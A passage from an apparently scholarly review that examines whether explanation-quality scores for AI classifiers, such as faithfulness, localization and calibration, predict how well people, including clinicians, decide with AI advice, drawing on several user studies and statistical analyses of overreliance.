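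Another group of users saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without consulting the classifier. On ImageNet, with correct and incorrect labels mixed, these users were right 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM users and 72.4% for users with no heatmap. People usually find the main object in a photograph without help, which may be why pointing to it more accurately made little difference.

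### Faithful heatmaps and learning to predict the model

Faithfulness should matter more when the task is to understand the model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave people such a task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so the heatmaps could help only by teaching something that applied to new images.

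Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In the first session of one task, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the classifier's output correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.39. Colin and colleagues then combined the three sessions into a single Utility score.

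In the first of three tasks, participants had to discover that a classifier used the background, such as snow, to tell huskies from wolves. The classifier got half the examples wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart, and the third used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet classifier often confused.

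One group in each task saw a control heatmap, which highlighted visually conspicuous parts of the image but carried no information about the classifier. This control is valuable because any heatmap might make people look harder. If that were the only effect that mattered, the control would help as much as a real explanation.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
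| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no explanation. In the leaf task, they did significantly better with Saliency, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. No method helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues conclude from the control that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the table supports this in only two of the three tasks.

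They then computed a faithfulness score for each method with the deletion metric, reversed so that higher is better, and compared it with Utility. They found no sign that more faithful methods were more useful. If anything, the relation was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks had some of the highest faithfulness scores. Low faithfulness didn't explain the failure with foxes either.

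The deletion metric may partly explain the negative slope. Wang and Wang found that it favours scattered pixels over solid patches. People probably find solid patches easier to read, so the metric could easily give more useful explanations lower scores. This would be a flaw in deletion rather than in faithfulness generally.

Colin and colleagues tried two other predictors. The first was visual complexity, which they estimated from how well a heatmap compresses as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps went with higher Utility in the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. The second was how similar the highlighted regions look in the two classes, which had a strong negative correlation with Utility across all methods and tasks. They suggest this is because a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't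 know which feature of the ears distinguishes the two. This explanation is convincing for the foxes, but much of the correlation could come from differences between the three tasks, so the similarity score may be better at identifying tasks where heatmaps are useless than at choosing between heatmaps.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, tested how well people and an emotion classifier could recognise happy and angry faces from only some of the pixels. They used three attribution methods to rank the pixels by importance to the classifier, then hid all but the top 5% to 60%. A better ranking should make the expression recognisable from fewer pixels. The 62 crowd workers did best with guided backpropagation, then layer-wise relevance propagation, then the plain gradient, and this order was clear and consistent. For the classifier, no method was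 clearly best, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

Biessmann and Refiano conclude in their title that the two kinds of metric are not correlated, but they compared rankings and reported no correlation coefficient. Their classifier was also a poor choice. According to their longer account of the experiment, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), it was right on about 59% of 114 faces. Because 69 of the faces were happy, answering "happy" every time would have scored 61%. If a classifier barely recognises expressions from whole faces, its accuracy on fragments is bound to be erratic, whichever method selects them.

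The workers' accuracy measures how recognisable the remaining pixels are and only indirectly how good the explanation is, because the outline of a mouth helps people recognise a smile whether or not the classifier used the mouth. When the classifier was wrong, workers also repeated its wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation, the method that made them most accurate overall. This may be partly because they chose "I don't know" less often with those images. Even so, it suggests that average accuracy can improve while a particular kind of error becomes more common.

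### Counterfactual metrics and people's ratings

The evidence on counterfactuals consists only of people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels, or predicted heart disease. Each person rated 12, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. People rated whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were correlated strongly enough that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

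They compared these ratings with seven automatic metrics, including the number of features changed, the size of the change and the distance to real cases in the training data. Only the trust score correlated significantly with average quality over all 85 counterfactuals ($r=0.307$). This score is calculated without any user input and measures how much closer the altered case lies to training examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

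Some correlations were much larger within single datasets, but they didn't hold across datasets. In the mushroom dataset, four metrics had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with ratings. In the obesity dataset, a partly different set of metrics had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52, and in the heart disease dataset no metric correlated significantly with any rating. Chance will have contributed to these results, because seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations, and about six of those would be significant at the 5% level even if the metrics were unrelated to the ratings.

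The signs of the correlations are also hard to interpret. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. They take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if higher numbers mean better ratings. If nobody reversed the scale, people preferred more and larger changes. This is plausible because one of the ratings was for sufficient detail, and a counterfactual that changes more features gives more detail. The trust score would then be higher for the explanations that people liked less. Either way, the strength of the correlations and the finding that they differ between datasets are the same.

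Liedeker and colleagues also tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and checked the predictions on explanations they had held back. Most results were worse than guessing the average rating every time. The best combination shown for heart disease used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction, but this is probably partly due to luck, since it was the best of 127 attempts. The failures aren't very informative either, because 25 to 30 explanations per dataset are too few to fit a model with seven inputs.

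### Three findings in favour of scores

The most encouraging result on decisions comes from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which studied users who can't see the image a model is describing. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words and can justify their answers. Blind people use such systems, and a fluent justification can easily convince someone who can't check it. The paper introduces two scores for these justifications. Visual fidelity is the fraction of details in the justification that a second model confirms are in the picture. Contrastiveness is how strongly the justification supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. Visual fidelity differs from faithfulness as used so far because it compares the explanation with the picture rather than with the model's internal process.

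Participants read a question, the model's answer and its justification, and judged whether the answer was correct. On one set of questions, also showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced overreliance by 15.4 points. Showing them a random number instead did not produce this improvement.

He and colleagues then showed different participants four kinds of score under the same label and compared the results with each score's calibration error. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of correct answers. Users were more accurate when the scores had a lower calibration error, and this error accounted for about 60% of the variance in both accuracy and overreliance.

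We would hope to see this from a useful metric, and it fits the chain from score to patient. A score that gives information about whether an answer is correct can help people decide whether to accept it. The localization and faithfulness metrics above were not designed to give that information.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that better explanations lead to better decisions. Participants with and without scores read the same justifications, so the benefit came from the number beside the text. Relabeling that number as a generic "AI confidence" made almost no difference, so a simpler source of confidence might have worked as well. For one of the models, LLaVA, the probability it gave its own answer had a calibration error of 0.046 on the questions where users gained most, lower than any of the explanation scores. Similarly, in Chapagai and colleagues' comparison on chest X-rays, network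 confidence removed more false flags than the heatmap score. On a harder set of questions, though, LLaVA's own probability was badly calibrated (0.356) and the product of the two explanation scores did much better (0.144), so explanation scores may be most useful where a model's confidence is unreliable.

The second positive finding comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), which uses large collections of brain MRI scans to compare seven metrics across eight attribution methods, two tasks and several network designs. The three benchmarks were two kinds of anatomical measurement and expert radiologists' assessments. One metric, robustness, agreed strongly with all three. Many conventional metrics had a negligible correlation with the benchmarks, and their values often depended more on the network's design than on the quality of the explanation.

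Robustness here means that the heatmaps stay similar when researchers retrain the same network from different random starting values. The stability metrics in the previous section instead involve altering the input. Robustness is a plausible metric because a brain region that appears in the heatmaps of several separately trained networks probably contains real information about the condition, whereas a pattern that appears in only one network may be an accident of training.

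But agreement with anatomy is a form of plausibility, and the radiologists assessed the explanations without using them to diagnose anyone. A network could also rely on a scanner artefact after every retraining. Its heatmaps would then be robust and accurately show what the network relied on, even though the model was bad. Still, the finding makes robustness a good candidate for testing with clinicians as they make decisions, and a better one than most commonly used metrics.

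The last positive finding links fidelity to trust. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies of explanations in clinical software. Studies that combined strong predictive performance with an explanation fidelity of at least 0.85 reported clinician trust 12 to 18 percentage points higher than studies that did not evaluate their explanations quantitatively.

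The comparison can't show that fidelity caused the trust. It has no low-fidelity group, only studies that didn't measure fidelity, and their explanations may have been just as faithful. The high-fidelity studies also had accurate models, which could raise trust on their own. Suppose 80% of clinicians trust an accurate model and 65% trust a weaker one, whatever explanation they see. If only the teams with accurate models measure fidelity, trust will be 15 points higher in their studies even though fidelity has no effect. Teams that measure fidelity may also involve clinicians earlier or design better screens, and the studies used different questions to measure trust.

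The gap must also come from a small number of studies, because only 16 of the 62 measured fidelity and only 9 collected trust or agreement scores. Abbas and colleagues state that the studies were too varied for a formal meta-analysis, although the review's subtitle calls it one, and they give no margin of error for the 12 to 18 points. Only an experiment that varied the fidelity of the explanations and nothing else could show whether fidelity caused the gap. Even then, higher trust would be an improvement only if clinicians still rejected wrong advice.

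### How much the weak correlations rule out

A correlation that isn't significant may mean that the metric doesn't predict human performance, or that the study was too small to detect a relationship. The relevant sample size is the number of things scored, which can be very small in a comparison of explanation methods even when hundreds of people take part.

| Comparison | Each data point is | Data points | Smallest significant $r$ (5% level) | Reported relation |
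|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | a photograph | 150 | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Liedeker and colleagues, all data | a counterfactual | 85 | 0.21 | 0.31 for one metric, below 0.1 in size for six |
| Liedeker and colleagues, one dataset | a counterfactual | 25 or 30 | 0.40 or 0.36 | up to 0.64 in size |
| Colin and colleagues, one task | an explanation method | 6 | 0.81 | weak or slightly negative |
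| He and colleagues | a kind of score | 4 | 0.95 | about 0.77 in size |

With six methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between faithfulness and usefulness were 0.6, high enough to make faithfulness a valuable guide, an experiment with six methods would detect it only about one time in five. An observed correlation of −0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.9 to 0.7. Colin and colleagues' results count against a very strong positive relation, especially since the pattern was similar in more than one task, but they don't rule out a moderate one. The favourable result in He and colleagues' comparison is also uncertain. The 60% of variance explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which is well short of significance with four kinds of score.

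Nguyen and colleagues had enough photographs, but their measure of the users was noisy. On ImageNet, 161 people made 30 judgements each, spread over 450 photographs and five conditions, which comes to about two judgements for each photograph with each explanation. Two answers say little about how well people in general would do with that heatmap. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

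$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of the human measure, the share of its variation that would persist with a new set of users. Nobody has published $\rho$ for this experiment. If it were one third, the correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true value of 0.38, and the range of −0.12 to 0.07 would become −0.21 to 0.12. Localization would then predict human performance modestly in one case and still hardly at all in the others. Noise in the human measure can make a relation look weaker than it is, but it is unlikely to be hiding a strong one.

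Studies may also find weak correlations because the explanations they compare are too alike. Researchers usually test established methods, and they drop the worst ones before starting. Nguyen and colleagues discarded three methods after a pilot because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. Liedeker and colleagues took every counterfactual from one procedure, which already tries to make changes small and realistic, although they did choose a varied sample of its output. If $r$ is the correlation over the full range of explanations and the scores in a study have only a fraction $u$ of the full standard deviation, the study should expect

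$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 when the spread of scores is half as large. Correlations also fall when people's results don't vary much. In the leaf task, average accuracy over the three sessions was between 82.6% and 85.0% for five of the six methods, so they barely differed in usefulness. However, a developer choosing between established methods faces the same narrow range, so the low correlation is the one that matters for that decision.

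Finally, almost all the participants were lay users. A radiologist might gain more from a well-placed heatmap, because knowing where to look is more useful to someone who can interpret what is there. Nguyen and colleagues' results faintly suggest this, since Grad-CAM's placement had a small correlation with accuracy for everyday objects and a negligible one for dog breeds, which few users knew. But Extremal Perturbation had no such correlation on either dataset. A radiologist might just as easily gain less, having already found the spot unaided. The 11 experts whom Nguyen and colleagues also tested were machine learning researchers judging photographs, and they reported no correlation for this group. No study here correlates explanation scores with the accuracy of clinicians' decisions, so the weak results for lay users give reason to doubt the scores in a clinic but don't show how they perform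 there.

### Faithfulness as a check on correctness

A defender of faithfulness metrics could accept all these results and deny that they matter, because the metrics are meant to test whether an explanation is true of the model, not to predict whether a person will find it helpful. Laboratories likewise check that a blood test measures the right substance before anyone studies whether patients who take it live longer, and that check is useful even though it doesn't show whether the test helps patients.

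Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, build this division into REX, a program that withholds a prediction when the explanation for it is poor. They distinguish machine-side failures, where the explanation doesn't reflect the model's reasoning, from human-side failures, where the user finds it unsatisfactory. A computer can detect machine-side failures from the model and the explanation alone, but detecting human-side failures requires feedback from people, so REX learns from both automatic measures and human feedback. If the two kinds of failure are this separate, we should expect a low correlation between faithfulness and human judgement, which is a reason to measure both.

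Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on five datasets, counting an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and using simulated judgements in place of human ones. REX separated good explanations from bad ones better than rival methods on every dataset, but part of this advantage is built in, because the labels for faithfulness and stability came from the same metrics that REX received as inputs. On data about sleep stages, ranking explanations by the model's confidence in its prediction scored 0.24, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More confident predictions therefore tended to have worse explanations, so a model's confidence can't replace checking the explanation.

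The experiments that seem to count against this defence also give it some support. Colin and colleagues' non-informative control is about as unfaithful as a heatmap can be, since it contains nothing about the classifier, and all six real methods beat it in the husky and leaf tasks. This suggests that an explanation needs some minimum faithfulness to teach anyone how the model works, and that other qualities decide how useful it is beyond that minimum. Abbas and colleagues make the same assumption when they call faithfulness "necessary but not sufficient for utility". If so, a study that compares only methods above the minimum would find little or no correlation between faithfulness and human performance.

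Safety is another reason for the check. Suppose a chest X-ray network relies on a mark left by a portable scanner, but a heatmap wrongly highlights the lung. Doctors would probably rate that heatmap highly and accept more of the network's flags. Their accuracy might even improve as long as sick patients were usually scanned with the portable machine. But at a hospital that used the machine for everyone, the mark would no longer indicate illness, and doctors could accept false flags. Human ratings and accuracy at the first hospital would not reveal this problem, while a good test of faithfulness could.

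The argument depends on a good test, and the disagreements in the previous section are a reason to doubt that current metrics provide one. A metric that correlates poorly with usefulness might still be an excellent check on correctness, but researchers would have to show this separately.

The defence also rules out the most common use of the scores, which is to rank methods and recommend the highest scorer. If faithfulness is a minimum requirement, a score can justify rejecting an explanation that fails it, but not preferring one acceptable explanation to another. SHAP's higher fidelity in Qureshi and colleagues' comparison would then be no reason to expect a clinician to make fewer mistakes with it than with LIME, if both had passed.

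## How an explanation changes what the user decides

Scores correlate only weakly with human performance, and experiments that record what people decide, and what they were looking at when they decided, give some idea why. They suggest that understanding, trust and satisfaction don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

Understanding an explanation may not help because using it takes work. To check a flag against a heatmap, a doctor has to study the map, recall what the disease looks like and compare the two, while accepting the flag takes almost no effort. Trust makes people more willing to accept advice in general, so a doctor who trusts the system more may accept more of both its correct and its false flags. Satisfaction may only reflect how easy the explanation was to read. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues,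 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

### Predicting the AI's answer and giving your own

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and the same simulated AI. For each meal, the AI answered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong on 6 of the 24. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. If the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the photographs of similar plates would make the mistake fairly obvious.

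In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. They also saw the true fat content, so they didn't need to know anything about food. Predicting the AI's answers is a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for real use, like the prediction tasks in Colin and colleagues' experiments. In the second experiment, 102 people gave their own answers about the fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 worked without the AI. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind of explanation for half of the meals.

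| Result | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Giving their own answer** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

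People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the version with similar plates, while people who made the decision themselves trusted and preferred the version with ingredients. Prediction accuracy also did not predict the results of the decision task. Accuracy was about the same for both kinds of explanation, even on meals where the explanation was wrong (40% and 41%), but people making the decision caught significantly more of the AI's errors with similar plates.

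Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. Overreliance was therefore 37% with similar plates and 52% with ingredients. This difference almost disappears in average accuracy. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so the figures in the table average about 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredients.

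A developer who followed the preferences of the real system's users would have chosen the version that let more errors through. Ratings from the prediction task favored the better version, but probably by luck, since prediction accuracy gave no reason to expect it. The experiments compared only two kinds of explanation, so they show that proxy results can mislead but can't show how often this happens.

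Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when answering a question about food. In the prediction task, people found the list of ingredients more demanding, which may be why they liked it less. In the decision task, they could accept the AI's answer without studying the list, perhaps taking its technical look as a sign of competence.

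A third study with 11 people, mostly graduate students, gives this theory some support. They thought aloud during the decision task, which presumably made them pay more attention to the explanations, and 8 of the 11 preferred similar plates, as in the prediction task. But they differed from the online workers in other ways. Many of them said similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet agreed with more of the errors in that condition, which is the opposite of the online result.

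The finding about overreliance is better supported than some of the others because it compares the same 65 people under both kinds of explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. They also report that adding explanations to the AI's answers raised people's accuracy from 68% to 74%, but their test treats about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, so it overstates the certainty of this result. Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

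### Measures of appropriate reliance

If trust and average accuracy can both hide the AI errors that users accept, researchers need to measure reliance more directly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to do this. They define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and the two don't always match. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them.

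The oldest approach measures overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. Both are simple to calculate, but they don't measure whether the advice changed the person's decision. If the AI misses a tumour that a doctor would have missed anyway, the doctor's agreement counts as overreliance even though the AI didn't cause the mistake.

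Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

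$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

For both, the best score is 1. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
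| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The doctor's accuracy rises from 72% to 83%. RAIR is 15/20, or 0.75, and RSR is 8/12, or 0.67. Overreliance is 12/20, or 60%, but in 8 of the 12 accepted errors, the AI's wrong answer was also the doctor's first answer. The doctor's final answer matches the AI's in 87 cases. This agreement rate, which 8 of the reviewed experiments reported, does not show how many of the 87 answers were wrong.

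Researchers don't always define overreliance the same way either. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only the cases where the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and divides them by all cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. For the same doctor, that gives 4/32, or 12.5%, instead of 60%. Readers therefore have to check the formula before comparing overreliance across experiments.

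Two experiments in the review used a third approach, from Cabitza and colleagues, which classifies every combination of first answer, AI advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Unlike RAIR and RSR, it can show, for example, how often doctors abandon a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

Asking people for a first answer, as some measures require, may reduce the overreliance that researchers are trying to measure. In experiments by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues discuss, people made their best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A doctor who sees the X-ray and the AI's flag together doesn't have to do this, so results from the 20 of 22 experiments that asked for a first answer may be too optimistic. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay users or crowd workers, often for tasks they knew little about.

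### Persuasion and team accuracy

A simple calculation shows how an explanation can improve average accuracy while making the system more dangerous. Let $p$ be the share of cases where the AI is right, $a$ the share of right advice that users accept and $b$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice produces the right one, and the human-AI team accuracy is

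$$A = p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and users accept right advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time. Team accuracy is $0.8\times0.85+0.2\times0.7=0.82$. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance of right advice to 95% and of wrong advice to 60%, team accuracy becomes $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.4=0.84$.

| Per 100 cases | AI right in 80%, before | AI right in 80%, after | AI right in 60%, before | AI right in 60%, after |
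|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 | 79 | 73 |

The explanation looks like an improvement where the AI is right in 80% of cases, but the number of accepted errors has doubled. Where the AI is right in only 60%, the same explanation reduces accuracy from 79% to 73%. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta a-(1-p)\,\Delta b$$

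Here $\Delta a$ is 0.10 and $\Delta b$ is 0.30, so the explanation raises accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 75% of cases. In all three collections, the chest X-ray flags that Chapagai and colleagues studied were right well under 75% of the time.

Explaining an AI's advice in this way may be unsafe even when the AI is more than 75% accurate, because accepting wrong advice can do more harm than rejecting correct advice. At 80% accuracy, the explanation prevents 8 wrongful rejections per 100 cases but adds 6 accepted errors. If an accepted error does more than a third more harm than a wrongful rejection, total harm increases even though accuracy improves.

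An informative explanation would raise acceptance of right advice and lower acceptance of wrong advice. If those rates became 90% and 20%, accuracy would be 88% with the more accurate AI and 86% with the less accurate one. The gap between the two acceptance rates would widen from 55 points without an explanation to 70 with the informative one, whereas the persuasive one would narrow it to 35.

The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when the AI gets worse. Users who notice frequent errors will probably become more sceptical, which would reduce the loss at 60%. But they may not notice, especially if they rarely learn how their cases turned out.

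### When a correct explanation supports wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 clinicians and medical students with AI explanations that varied in quality. The participants had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The suggestions came with no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for 20.

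Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was clinically correct. Like visual fidelity, this rating compares the explanation with the image, not with the model. An explanation can be fairly correct even when the advice is wrong, for example if it describes a real shadow in the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong advice, they found that more correct explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, and a poor explanation helped participants notice the mistake. In another case, a highly rated explanation led them to agree with the AI's wrong suggestion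 of bleeding in the lungs.

The effect was clearest for explanations that included a heatmap. When the advice was right but the explanation poor, or the advice wrong but the explanation good, accuracy with heatmaps was 4.9 percentage points lower than with no explanation. When explanation quality matched the correctness of the advice, a heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points. Participants seem to have treated the explanation as evidence about the advice, which is sensible because wrong advice usually came with worse explanations, but leads to errors when the two don't match.

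A higher factual correctness score therefore predicts fewer mistakes on some cases and more on others. The overall relationship depends on how often the AI is right, as in the calculation above. A hospital would need to look at the two groups of cases separately, but nobody knows which group a case belongs to when the decision is made.

Text explanations alone caused the most overreliance. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text was also highly rated, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than when they saw no explanation. Yet they ranked text as their favourite and heatmaps as their least favourite. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made the suggestions in every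 condition.

Kayser and colleagues also timed the decisions. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The quality of the explanation did not predict response time in this experiment.

These results are stronger evidence about the type of explanation than about its quality. The researchers gave every participant all four types, but they didn't randomly assign good and bad explanations to the same X-ray, so easy images could have affected the results, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. Easy images are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the statistical model adjusts for differences in difficulty between X-rays and the condition without explanations provides a baseline for similar images. However, several of the differences only just reach significance, and an experiment that varied the explanation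 for the same image would be a better test.

### Swapping good explanations for faulty ones

An experiment on insulin doses came closer to that design. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a dose and lists the ten factors that contributed most to it, such as recent blood glucose readings and earlier injections. Eight doctors used the system, four with one to three years of experience and four with more. In the main test, adding genuine explanations to the recommended dose reduced dosing errors slightly, but not significantly.

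For 10 further tests, the researchers replaced the genuine explanations with faulty ones. They shuffled the list so that factors appeared with other factors' contributions, and experts checked that nothing on it happened to make medical sense. The doctors still saw the AI's recommended dose, and nobody told them that the explanations were faulty.

With faulty lists, the benefit doctors had gained from genuine explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, particularly for junior doctors. This experiment gives the most direct evidence in this section that an explanation's content can affect decisions. If doctors had only needed to see some explanation, or had ignored the list entirely, faulty lists should have worked as well as genuine ones.

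It is less clear how much worse the doctors' doses became. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined dose accuracy and confidence, and they don't report accuracy separately for faulty explanations. A doctor who recognises that the explanation is nonsense may reasonably feel less confident while prescribing the same dose, and this could appear as harm in the combined score. With eight doctors and ten cases, a few decisions could also change the result substantially.

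The comparison was also extreme. It suggests that a nonsensical explanation is worse than a sensible one, much as Colin and colleagues found with non-informative heatmaps in two of three tasks. It doesn't show that doctors make better decisions with an explanation that scores 0.9 than with one that scores 0.8, and comparisons of explanation methods usually report differences like that.

It is also unclear whether the genuine explanations were good because they were plausible or because they were faithful to the model. Doctors had helped to adjust the method until its explanations agreed with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L after a lower insulin dose, and the original method listed this combination as a reason to reduce the next dose. After the adjustment, it became a reason to increase the dose. A doctor would expect that,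 but if the model had learned the wrong relationship, the adjustment would have hidden the fault. Shuffling the list damages both qualities, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) varied the safety of the advice rather than the explanations. The simulation, at Imperial College London, placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors then saw a recommendation on a screen and could change their doses. They believed the recommendations came from an AI, but the researchers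 had written them and, for two of the six patients, made them unsafe by setting a dose far too high or too low.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. This is reassuring, but the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and subtler errors would probably get past more doctors. The doctors also had no time pressure and only one patient to think about.

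Four explanations appeared beside every recommendation: the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, the three most influential past cases, and a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. If these explanations had helped doctors catch unsafe advice, one might expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice was unsafe.

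Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with glasses that recorded where the doctors looked, which worked properly for 19 of the 38. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not significant, and the researchers calculated that the sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. Festor and colleagues add that doctors didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

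Most doctors probably recognised a dangerous dose from their own training and didn't need to find out why the AI had recommended it. But eye movements only roughly indicate what a doctor is thinking, because a doctor might take in a useful explanation at a glance or stare at a confusing one for a long time.

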